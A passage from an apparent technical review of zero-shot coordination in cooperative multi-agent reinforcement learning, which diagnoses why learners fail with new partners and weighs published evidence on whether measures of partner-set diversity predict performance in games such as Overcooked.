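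A learner that only chooses among its stored responses at the start of an episode cannot have a negative gap. The gap can be negative if the learner switches between responses partway through, or if the stored responses were poorly trained.

The split also depends on what the stored responses happened to learn. If the response trained with the partner at A had learned to follow its partner, it would earn 8 at C, and the coverage gap would disappear even though the partner set had not changed.

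### Finding the cause of a low score

Three tests, in order of increasing cost, separate the possible causes:

1. Test the learner with each of its training partners, and compare its return with that of the response trained for that partner.
2. Play every stored response with the new partner, and compare the highest return with the learner's.
3. Train a fresh best response to the new partner, and compare its return with the highest from step 2.

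With a training partner, the coverage gap is zero if the stored response is well trained, so a low return in step 1 suggests that the learner has failed. This happened to a learner that Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis trained on an equal mixture of scenarios in a cooking game (*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, 2025). In one of the two kitchens, its return in its worst training scenario stayed close to zero.

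Step 2 needs no further training if the designer has kept the responses. With 24 stored responses and 12 new partners, the step takes 288 pairings. As with worst-case scores, the designer should replay the winning response in new episodes before calculating the gaps. If that response still scores much higher than the learner, there is a learner gap, regardless of the result of step 3.

If no stored response does well with a partner, step 3 tests whether a better one exists. If a newly trained response gets a far higher return than the stored ones, the partner set has a coverage gap. If it does no better, the partner may limit the return any agent can get, or the training may have failed. The designer should use the highest return found in any step as the estimate of the best possible return.

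### A partner that training samples too rarely

A partner can be in the set and still have little influence on the learner. In the one-shot corner game, suppose nine in ten training games are with a partner at A and the rest are with a partner at B, and the learner cannot tell which partner it has. Going to A earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, going to C or D earns 6, and going to B earns 1. The learner therefore always goes to A and earns 0 with the partner at B. The coverage gap with that partner is 0, and the learner gap is 10.

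| Share of games with the partner at A | Best choice on average | Return with A | Return with B | Average in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | A | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 50% | C or D | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10% | B | 0 | 10 | 9 |

If the learner can identify its partner, it can earn 10 with either one at any of these weights. But the weights affect how strongly training rewards it for learning to tell them apart. Doing so would gain a learner that always goes to A only 1 more point on average under the nine-to-one mixture, compared with 4 for a learner that always goes to C under the equal mixture.

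Equal weights do not guarantee equal attention either. Zhao and colleagues argue that a learner trained on the average return may exploit partners that are easy to work with and ignore the others. MEP therefore ranks the n partners from 1 for the highest return with the current learner to n for the lowest, and samples them as follows:

- probability of choosing a partner = its rank^β ÷ the sum of all ranks^β

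With four partners and β = 1, the probabilities are 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. With β = 3, they are 1, 8, 27 and 64 per cent. As β grows, training approaches a *maximin* objective, which is to maximise the lowest return with any partner. In an ablation with β set to zero, which makes the weights equal, MEP did less well with an imitation of human players.

Villin and colleagues adjust the scenario weights during training. Their algorithm estimates the learner's return in every scenario, shifts weight towards the scenarios with the lowest returns, and trains the learner on the new mixture. A second version favours the scenarios with the highest regret instead. Both versions draw one scenario in twenty without using the weights, to keep the estimates for rarely drawn partners current.

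They compared these rules with equal weights in two kitchens, using the same ten training partners, the same number of training steps and three random seeds. The new partners came from the same training procedure with a different seed. The last column gives results with partners from Melting Pot, a separate published benchmark.

| Weights | Training: average | Training: worst | New: average | New: worst | Melting Pot: average |
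|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards low returns | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 273.8 |
| Towards high regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 206.8 |
| Equal | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 171.8 |

Training with equal weights is meant to maximise the average return over the training scenarios, but it produced the lowest average return on them, so the learner had not found the best policy for that objective. Villin and colleagues suggest that changing the weights during training acts like a curriculum and encourages the learner to explore.

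Favouring partners with low returns has a drawback when a partner is weak. For example, a partner that reaches its corner only half the time will keep getting extra weight after the learner has mastered it. Weighting by regret avoids this, because regret would then be zero, but it requires a best response to every training partner. Villin and colleagues think that poor estimates of these best responses may explain why the regret version did worse in the kitchens.

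Concentrating training on the worst case can also deprive the learner of practice with other partners. Villin and colleagues trained a learner with nine partners in a three-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the players' rewards differ. Weighting partners by low returns left the learner facing only one that always defects, so it never learned what to do with a cooperative one. Its largest regret over the training partners was 9.00, compared with 4.97 for equal weights and 3.79 for weighting by regret.

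Researchers disagree about which rule suits cooperative games. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) favours regret, because optimising for the lowest return does not guarantee that training explores the possible partners effectively. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) prioritises partners in environments with low returns, and argues that sampling by regret is hard to transfer from competitive games to games with a shared reward.

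Villin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new partners, but it requires a training partner whose action probabilities are similar to the new partner's. If the two partners' probabilities differ by at most ε in total in every state, the learner's returns with them differ by less than ε × (number of steps)² × largest reward ÷ 2. For a 400-step Overcooked episode with a reward of 20 per soup, even an ε of 0.01 gives a limit of 16,000 points, far more than any team earns.

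### Too little information to identify the partner

Rahman, Cui and Stone describe earlier ad hoc teamwork methods as having one component that infers the teammate's policy from limited interaction and another that chooses actions to suit it. A failure in either can cause a learner gap. To find out which one failed, the designer can bypass the inference by giving the learner the identity of the training partner whose best response is closest to the one the new teammate needs. If the return rises to that of the best stored response, the learner can produce the response but can't identify when to use it.

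Some of this gap may be unavoidable, as it is in the one-shot corner game, where the learner has to choose before it sees any evidence about its partner. Over repeated games, the gap should shrink as the learner sees more evidence. A gap that stays constant suggests that the learner cannot use the evidence or lacks the right response to its partner.

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* points out that distinct partners can produce similar observations if the movements that distinguish them happen out of the learner's view. Its method, PIP, gives the learner a separate memory trained to predict where the partner is and what it will do, both in the next few steps and later in the episode. Training uses the partner's true positions and actions as targets, but in use the learner has only its own observations.

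With 12 new partners, PIP averaged 249.0 in an open kitchen and 125.8 in a ring-shaped one, compared with 165.5 and 77.3 for the next-best method. In a forced-coordination kitchen, its lead of 25.4 to 24.0 was well within the margin of error. PIP also generates its training partners differently, using both agents' views to learn a model of partner behaviour, so these scores do not show how much of the improvement came from better inference.

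Inference also depends on the partner set. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) notes that inference methods need a generative model of the partners, recordings of their play, or access to their policies in advance.

### One network for conflicting conventions

A learner may be able to identify its partners and still fail because one network has to produce opposite actions in similar situations. For example, Macop's average improvement fell from 60 to 9 per cent when its learner had one output head instead of several. To test for this, a designer can train the learner with two conflicting partners, first separately and then together, telling it each time which partner it has. If it learns to work with each alone but not with both together, the problem is in the network or its training.

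A learner can also settle on a compromise during training before it discovers how to adapt. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob guesses the number. A correct guess earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Either player can instead bail out for 0 points. Bob learns the true number after every round.

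Different Alices use different codes. A Bob who ignores the code and guesses at random loses half a point per round on average, so always bailing out is better. But if each number has its own signal, Bob can do much better by bailing out only when he does not yet know what a signal means. Once he has learned three signals, he can work out the fourth, so he earns at least 13 points with any such code, including codes he has never seen.

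This strategy can also produce a large negative learner gap. Suppose the only stored response fits a code that matches the new one except that two signals are swapped. That response is right half the time and earns 0 on average, while the adaptive Bob earns at least 13. The coverage gap is 16 and the learner gap is −13 or lower.

In the experiment, a single learner trained with a small pool of Alices did about as well as a method that chose among specialised Bobs. As the pool grew, the single learner fell behind and settled on a fixed strategy. So a larger partner set can narrow the coverage gap while widening the learner gap.

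### Changing the learner and keeping the partners

Two learners that use the same partner set and stored responses have equal coverage gaps with any new partner, so any difference in their returns is a difference in learner gap. Villin and colleagues' comparison of sampling weights meets this condition, as does Ni and colleagues' comparison of two ways to learn from one pool of partners.

Their method, TBS, works as follows:

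1. It groups the training partners by how well they play with one another's teammates.
2. It trains one specialist response for each group.
3. It trains a network for each group to predict a partner's next subtask, such as picking up an onion, and another network to make the same prediction for all the groups.
4. In play, it starts with a random specialist. It then switches to the specialist whose group's predictions are closest to those of the general network.

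The similarity between two teams is the sum of their two cross-play returns divided by the sum of their self-play returns. In the corner game, this is 0 for teams at A and B, and 12 ÷ 18 = 0.67 for teams at A and C. Grouping similar teams saves training, but it can create a learner gap. If TBS put A and C in one group, a specialist that always went to A would earn 2 less with the partner at C than it could have.

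Ni and colleagues trained TBS and a single learner with ten partners in each of seven Overcooked kitchens, then tested them with ten new partners. TBS matched or beat the single learner in six kitchens when the agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. TBS's extra networks may explain some of its advantage, but not all of it, because TBS did worse without its inference step.

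In the Counter Circuit kitchen, Ni and colleagues varied the number of training partners from 5 to 75 and tested with 25 new ones. Both learners improved with more partners, but TBS improved more. If returns level off as the partner set grows, a designer should therefore try a different learner before concluding that more partners won't help.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) compares three learners on each of three partner sets. A single best-response learner trains with the partners directly. GAMMA trains with new partners from a generative model of the set. The paper's own method, TALENTS, also uses a generative model, but groups the strategies it has learned and gives the learner its training partner's group. During play, TALENTS infers the group from the partner's actions.

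Each partner set had 24 members. The next table gives average scores with 12 new partners. Reward shaping produced both these partners and the third training set.

| Partner set | Learner | Open | Hallway | Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | TALENTS | 710 | 636 | 596 | 34 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | GAMMA | 617 | 538 | 395 | 38 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Single | 427 | 366 | 289 | 56 |
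| MEP | TALENTS | 721 | 641 | 568 | 37 |
| MEP | GAMMA | 682 | 575 | 369 | 32 |
| MEP | Single | 437 | 440 | 336 | 50 |
| Reward-shaped | TALENTS | 842 | 643 | 648 | 57 |
| Reward-shaped | GAMMA | 574 | 513 | 388 | 48 |
| Reward-shaped | Single | 470 | 454 | 640 | 79 |

In the Open kitchen, replacing the single learner with TALENTS raised the score from 427 to 710 with the Fictitious Co-Play partners. Keeping the single learner and switching to reward-shaped partners raised it only to 470. In the Ring kitchen, either change alone roughly doubled the score, from 289 to 596 or 640. The best remedy can vary between kitchens in the same game.

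This comparison is less clean than the one by Ni and colleagues, because TALENTS and GAMMA train with generated partners and the single learner does not. GAMMA is therefore the closer match for TALENTS. Some differences between TALENTS and GAMMA are small compared with the standard errors, which reach 108 points in the Hallway kitchen, but the differences in the Ring kitchen are much larger than the errors. In a study with 119 people, TALENTS also had significantly higher team scores than both other learners.

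The single learner won in Forced Coordination with every partner set. According to the paper, this happened because many generated partners were unskilled, so TALENTS and GAMMA seldom earned a reward to learn from. TALENTS made this worse by using MEP's sampling rule, which directed more training towards the weak partners.

TALENTS can also follow a partner that changes strategy during an episode. After each of the partner's moves, it increases the weight of the groups that predicted the move well, then shares a small part of the total weight equally among all groups. Suppose there are two groups, and each move is nine times as likely under one as under the other. After ten moves that fit the first group, a method without sharing would favour the second only after eleven moves that fit it. If a tenth of the weight is shared after every move, two such moves are enough to raise the second group's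 weight to about 80 per cent. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode, a version without sharing failed to adjust and received less reward afterwards.

The paper states that when a partner uses a truly new strategy, TALENTS does no worse than the best response to the closest strategy seen in training. That would limit the learner gap and leave the coverage gap unchanged. But the theorem behind this claim limits errors in predicting the partner's actions, not how much return the agent loses. For example, the two partners that turn opposite ways in the middle of the top edge are hard to tell apart until they turn, and an agent that goes to the wrong corner can lose the whole reward.

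## Whether the measures predict performance with new partners

A measure of variety helps a designer only if partner sets that score higher on it produce learners that do better with new partners. To check this directly, a researcher would score many partner sets, train the same kind of learner on each for the same number of steps, and test every learner with the same held-out partners. Published comparisons tend to include only a few sets, which usually differ in several ways at once.

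### Whether more partners help

McKee and colleagues, who introduced expected action variation, found that training with more varied partners improved agents' performance in some of their games but not all. They raised variety partly by enlarging the group of agents that trained together, so the more varied groups were also larger. Agents from these groups may do better because of the variety or because of the number of partners.

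For ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues trained learners with sets of 12, 24 and 36 partners. Larger sets clearly helped only in kitchens with several recipes, probably because partners can differ in more ways there, so an extra partner is more likely to require a response that no partner already in the set requires. The gains were also smaller when the test partners were experts. Wang and colleagues conclude that current methods do not generate enough varied expert partners for training.

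A comparison in *PopGen* suggests that adding training partners can do almost nothing to improve performance with new ones. In its plain self-play condition, each learner trained with four partners from four separate training runs. Fictitious Co-Play used the same kind of runs but kept three versions of each agent, from early, middle and late in training, for a total of twelve partners. The table gives the average reward with held-out partners.

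| Game | Self-play, 4 partners | Fictitious Co-Play, 12 partners |
|---|---|---|
| Point-Mass Rendezvous | 1.01 | 0.93 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Predator-Prey | 1.21 | 1.27 |
| Overcooked | 63 | 41 |

The gap between the Overcooked figures could easily be due to chance, because their standard deviations over five runs are 65 and 52 points. The eight additional partners followed the same strategies as the original four, but with less skill. They gave the learner practice with weaker teammates but few new conventions to learn.

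### One to eight distinct partners on a fixed budget

*PopGen* also varied the number of distinct partners in one Overcooked kitchen, comparing sets of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 while keeping the amount of training fixed. Every learner trained with a pool of eight partners. Copies filled the remaining places in smaller sets, so a set of one was eight copies of the same partner. The study generated five separate sets of each size and trained one learner on each. The 30 results therefore reflect chance differences between sets as well as between training runs.

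*PopGen* reports three trends:

- The average distance between the partners' written descriptions rose from 0 with one partner to 0.51 with four, then levelled off.
- The average reward with held-out partners rose by 34 per cent when the fourth partner joined, and it too levelled off after that.
- The reward with the hardest held-out partner was about zero in all ten runs with one or two partners. It jumped with the third, and reached as much as 39 points on average in the larger sets.

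The result for the hardest partner is the most convincing, because all ten learners trained with one or two partners had a near-total failure. The 34 per cent rise is less certain. In the paper's main comparison, learners trained with four partners averaged 121 points, with a standard deviation of 59 over five runs. If scores in the size experiment varied as much, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 37 points, which is larger than the 31 points gained in a 34 per cent rise to 121.

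The levelling-off at four may be due more to the test than to the game. All four held-out partners do only part of the job. Two load the pot but never serve, and the other two serve but never fetch an onion. In the main comparison, PopGen's learners behaved nearly the same way with both partners that serve, putting 5.2 onions in the pot per episode and starting it 4.9 times. A learner that can take over either half of the work has most of what this test requires, and it can learn that from a few partners. If the test partners differed in finer ways, such as which pot they prefer, learners might keep improving with larger training sets.

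It is also unclear whether the distance between descriptions predicts anything that a simple count of partners does not. Suppose that any two different descriptions are 0.6 apart, close to the 0.61 that PopGen's method averaged over 30 Overcooked descriptions. If the average covers all eight places in the pool, including the copies, it rises with the number of distinct partners even though no new description is more unusual than the earlier ones:

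| Distinct partners | Pairs of places with different partners, out of 28 | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 26 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.60 |

This calculation gives the published value of 0.51 at four partners and also flattens out beyond four. To separate the effect of distance from the effect of the number of partners, a researcher could compare sets of four similar descriptions with sets of four dissimilar ones.

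### Equal scores and unequal results

Another experiment in *PopGen* uses the same descriptions to create two sets of partners, one written as programs and the other trained on written reward functions, so both sets have the same text diversity. Yet in all four games, learners trained with the programs earned more with held-out partners.

The programs also followed their descriptions more closely. The gap was widest in Level-Based Foraging and Overcooked, the games where learners with reward-trained partners also struggled most. A designer who scores only the descriptions would miss this difference.

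Counting the conventions that a set of partners covers can also be misleading. In Point-Mass Rendezvous, two agents earn a reward of 2 if they meet at the same one of four landmarks, much as in the corner game. Each self-play partner mostly went to one landmark, so the landmarks covered by each set of four partners are easy to count. Of the five sets, one covered all four landmarks, three covered three, and one had partners that all preferred the same landmark, for an average of 2.8.

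Even the learner whose partners covered all four landmarks scored zero with at least one held-out partner. On average, the five learners scored a perfect 2.00 with a partner that picked the landmark closest to the learner. They averaged 0.80 with a partner that always headed for the landmark farthest from itself, and 0.40 with one that first approached the learner and then left for a distant landmark. The training partners could show a learner all four destinations, but they may not have taught it how to read a partner that moves in an unfamiliar way. One run is limited evidence, but it does show that covering every destination does not guarantee success.

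### The most varied partner set did worst

The clearest evidence against behavioural diversity as a predictor comes from Hedayatian and colleagues, who compared five partner sets in six Overcooked kitchens. They took four sets from ZSC-Eval, which were generated with Fictitious Co-Play, MEP (which rewards the entropy of the partners' average policy), TrajeDi (which rewards differences between trajectories) and HSP (which gives partners hidden preferences for certain events). The fifth came from their own quality-diversity search, which looks for good teams that complete different numbers of each subtask.

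Learners of the same kind trained on each set for 50 million steps, with three random seeds, and were then tested with ZSC-Eval's partners. The last column of the table shows their average return with these new partners, scaled so that kitchens with high and low returns are comparable.

| Partner set | Variance in skill | Spread of subtasks | Partner-swap score | Result with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
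| HSP | 14.32 | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| MEP | 16.97 | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 16.24 | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 16.36 | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| Quality-diversity | 4.77 | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The quality-diversity set has the widest spread of subtasks and the worst result. A joint score for behaviour and skill, which adds each team's return to its subtask counts, ranks the five sets in the same order as the subtask counts alone. Hedayatian and colleagues report that variance in skill has a rank correlation of 0.3 with the final result, while both measures of spread have a correlation of −0.4. They conclude that diversity in the training set is not a good indicator of performance with new partners.

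Five sets are too few to establish how a measure relates to performance. There are 120 ways to rank five sets, so one can calculate exactly how often unrelated rankings would give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one, in either direction. Recalculating the correlations without one of the sets shows how much they depend on it.

| Measure | Correlation, all five sets | Chance of one this strong if unrelated | Correlation without the quality-diversity set |
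|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in skill | 0.3 | 68% | −0.4 |
| Spread of subtasks | −0.4 | 52% | 0.2 |
| Spread of subtasks and returns | −0.4 | 52% | 0.2 |
| Partner-swap score | 0.7 | 23% | 0.4 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With five sets, only a correlation of 1 or −1 would be. Removing the quality-diversity set reverses the sign of the correlation for the first three measures. Removing HSP as well reverses it again for the two measures of spread, because among the remaining three sets, MEP has the narrowest spread and the best result, while Fictitious Co-Play has the widest spread and the worst result.

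Results for each kitchen would be more informative than averages over all six. They would show whether the quality-diversity set did badly in every kitchen or only in some, and whether a wide spread of subtasks hurt other sets in the same kitchens.

### How the quality-diversity set differed

The quality-diversity set also differs from the others in ways that have little to do with variety. Its search began with one trained agent and changed only the last layer of that agent's network. Fictitious Co-Play starts each training run from a different random seed and keeps untrained, half-trained and finished versions of each agent. The quality-diversity partners may therefore share habits that their subtask counts do not capture.

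They also vary much less in skill, with a variance of 4.77 against at least 14 for every other set. ZSC-Eval adds weaker versions of the test partners it selects, so a learner that has practised mainly with partners of similar skill may be at a disadvantage, however varied their subtasks are.

The spread score is also high partly because the search was designed to fill an archive defined by subtask counts, and the score uses the same kind of counts. A set optimised for a measure will usually score well on it, so the score is a less reliable guide to that set than it might be to sets built in other ways.

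HSP's first place has its own confound, because its training partners are similar to ZSC-Eval's test partners. Its learner may have done well because it had already trained with partners of this kind. The result is therefore not clear evidence for spread of subtasks as a measure, even though HSP has the second-widest spread.

Finally, every learner had the same amount of training, so a learner whose partners behaved in more ways had less practice with each behaviour. A single network can also learn a compromise when its partners require conflicting responses. Training with the quality-diversity partners might have worked better with a longer run or a learner that keeps separate responses. Still, the experiment shows that using the most varied set of partners does not always improve an ordinary learner.

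### The partner-swap test

Hedayatian and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the learners treated their partners. If a learner builds up a picture of its partner during an episode, then replacing the partner halfway through should disrupt its play. If it behaves the same way with everyone, the replacement should make little difference. Their test has three steps:

1. Pair the learner with training partner i for a whole episode, and record the average return, Jᵢᵢ.
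2. Pair it with partner i for the first half of an episode and partner j for the second half, and record the average return, Jᵢⱼ.
3. Calculate Jᵢᵢ − Jᵢⱼ for every pair of partners, and average the results.

A higher score means that swapping partners hurts the team more. The researchers interpret it as a sign that the learner has an implicit *theory of mind*, psychology's term for the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. Here the term means only that the learner's choices depend on what its partner did earlier. The correlation between the score and results on new partners is 0.7, the strongest in the study, but it falls to 0.4 without the quality-diversity set.

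A repeated version of the corner game shows what the test captures and what it misses. Each episode has ten rounds, and some partners always go to A while others always go to B. Three imaginary learners play it:

| Learner | Same partner throughout | Partner changes after round 5 | Swap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to C | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Needs one round to identify its first partner and two to notice a change | 90 | 70 | 20 |
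| Needs one round for either | 90 | 80 | 10 |

The test correctly gives the lowest score to the learner that ignores its partner. But the third learner scores lower than the second, even though it adapts faster and earns more. On the grid, where agents can see each other, a learner that follows its partner from moment to moment would score close to 0. A low score can therefore mean either that a learner ignores its partner or that it adapts almost immediately.

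The swap score also depends on the scale of returns. If one learner normally earns 200 points and another earns 20, and each loses a tenth of its return after a swap, the first scores 20 and the second scores 2. This could produce some correlation between the swap score and performance even if all the learners modelled their partners equally well. Dividing each loss by the return without a swap would remove this effect.

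The quality-diversity learner's score of −8.55 is harder to interpret. Hedayatian and colleagues suggest that this learner's policy does not depend on its partner. Such a policy should score about 0, because over all pairs the swaps to better partners cancel out the swaps to worse ones. A negative score means that the team earned more, on average, when the learner's partner changed. That could happen if the partners were specialists and the learner did not fill in for them. A partner that only loads pots and a partner that only serves might each earn nothing alone, yet deliver soup if the second takes over from the first.

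A designer has to train a learner before calculating the swap score, so the score doesn't depend on the partner set alone. It may be more useful for diagnosing a finished learner than for choosing a partner set. Hedayatian and colleagues propose using it as a training target, and leave a version that doesn't require a trained learner to future work.

### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

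Agents may instead fail with new partners mostly because they have memorised one environment. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) by training agents only with themselves but in a constantly changing environment, a method they call cross-environment cooperation (CEC). McKee and colleagues had already found that training on many generated levels improved agents' performance on new levels.

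Jha and colleagues first used a small grid game in which two agents start on opposite sides and must enter different green squares. In a fixed layout, self-play agents settle on a convention, such as one going up and the other going down, and agents from separate runs often clash. If the squares and starting positions move every episode, "go up" is no longer reliable, and the agents have to learn to act based on where everyone is. CEC agents had never trained on the fixed layout, but when agents from separate runs were paired there, they earned 0.931 of the maximum, compared with 0.955 for an ideal partner.

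The researchers then built a generator that can produce about 10^17 solvable Overcooked kitchens. They trained CEC agents and three kinds of single-kitchen agent for 3 billion steps each, with six seeds per method. The single-kitchen agents used plain self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or E3T, which mixes random actions into the partner's policy. CEC agents had the best cross-play scores in the five standard kitchens, even though they, unlike the other agents, had not trained in them. In 100 new kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero.

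CEC's results count against using any measure of partner variety to predict performance with new partners. A CEC agent trains only with itself, so its partner set would get the lowest possible score, yet it coordinated better with unfamiliar agents than agents trained with varied partners did. Cross-play between agents trained by the same method can be misleading, since they may all have learned the same habits. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents trained by different methods, and CEC did well there too.

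Results were mixed when eighty people played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. CEC agents earned significantly more than Fictitious Co-Play agents but less than E3T agents, which had trained in the test kitchens. Participants still rated the CEC agents as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others, and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC agents may lose points because they adapt to people who play poorly.

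Changing the environment removes conventions that depend on a fixed layout, but others can remain. Jha and colleagues made a harder version of their grid game with two pairs of coloured squares, so that the agents also had to agree on a colour. CEC's cross-play score in the fixed layout fell to 0.404, though it still beat Fictitious Co-Play (0.251) and self-play (0.083). The drop suggests that varying the layout does little to help agents agree on one of several equally good options.

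### Varying both

Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in a game closer to the corner game, where two agents must meet at one of two goals. CEC agents did well when the goals moved but worse with agents from other training runs. When both the goals and the partner were new, CEC earned about half as much as the researchers' own method, cross-environment co-play (CECP), which varies both.

CECP trains several self-play agents across many generated environments and keeps an early, a middle and a late version of each. It then trains a learner with these partners across the same range of environments. The learner also has to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating what its partner will do.

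In Overcooked's standard kitchens, CECP had higher cross-play scores than CEC and the single-kitchen methods, although it had not trained in those kitchens. In the human study, 73 people each played with six kinds of agent in one of two kitchens. They scored significantly higher with CECP than with any of the others, which included CEC, MEP and CoMeDi.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how differently each method's partners act, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the action probabilities of eight partners. The first two rows below show the kitchens where people played.

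| Kitchen | CECP | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 0.245 | 0.384 | 0.409 | 0.456 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.334 | 0.377 | 0.366 | 0.493 |
| All five standard kitchens | 0.299 | 0.309 | 0.336 | 0.429 |

CECP's partners had the lowest divergence in both of those kitchens, yet its learner did best with people. The distance between the two most similar partners is no better a guide, since it was also lowest for CECP in both kitchens. A designer who chose a partner set by comparing actions in the test kitchen would have picked CoMeDi's.

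This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the partners, because CECP's learner also trained in many more kitchens and had the extra prediction task. Without that task, its cross-play scores were clearly lower. The divergence scores also measure the partners' behaviour in one kitchen at a time and leave out their behaviour in thousands of others. The comparison does show that a learner doesn't need partners with very different actions in the kitchen where it will work.

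The two research groups got different results from combining both kinds of variety. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's noisy partners to CEC, the average cross-play score in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. During training, the combined version earned about half as much as CEC alone in the same number of steps, and the researchers think it needed a larger network and more time. Half of the partner's behaviour in that experiment was random, whereas CECP's partners were agents trained in many kitchens, with conventions that a learner could recognise. This difference in partner variety may explain some of the difference in results, along with the prediction task.

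### What supports each measure

The evidence for the measures differs in both kind and strength. The table includes the results for L-BRDiv, which searches for partners that need different responses.

| Measure | Best evidence in favour | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct partners | Near-zero worst-case reward with one or two partners in *PopGen*, and a jump with three | Twelve partners from four training runs did no better than four |
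| Differences in actions | Gains in some of McKee and colleagues' games | Larger groups were also more varied, and CECP did best with the lowest divergence |
| Spread of completed subtasks | Second-widest spread in the set with the best result | Widest spread in the set with the worst result |
| Distance between descriptions | Rises along with reward up to four partners in *PopGen* | Rises with the number of partners, and misses how faithfully they follow the descriptions |
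| Number of different responses required | More of the needed responses and higher returns for L-BRDiv in two small games | The designers knew how many responses each game needed |
| Partner-swap score | Correlation of 0.7 over five sets | Requires a trained learner, and may penalise fast adaptation |

Measures based on responses have the best theoretical support, because how well a learner does with a new partner depends directly on whether it has a suitable response. The experiments that support them compare a few methods in games small enough for the researchers to list the responses in advance. The evidence for the other measures comes mostly from Overcooked, where a learner can do well by doing whatever its partner leaves undone.

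A more decisive study would need more partner sets. If a measure's true correlation with performance were 0.7, a researcher would need about 14 sets for an 80% chance of a significant result, or about 30 sets if the correlation were 0.5. Using 30 sets is feasible, since *PopGen*'s size experiment already used 30 sets and 30 learners. Its design also allows a comparison among the five sets of each size, which differ only in their partners.
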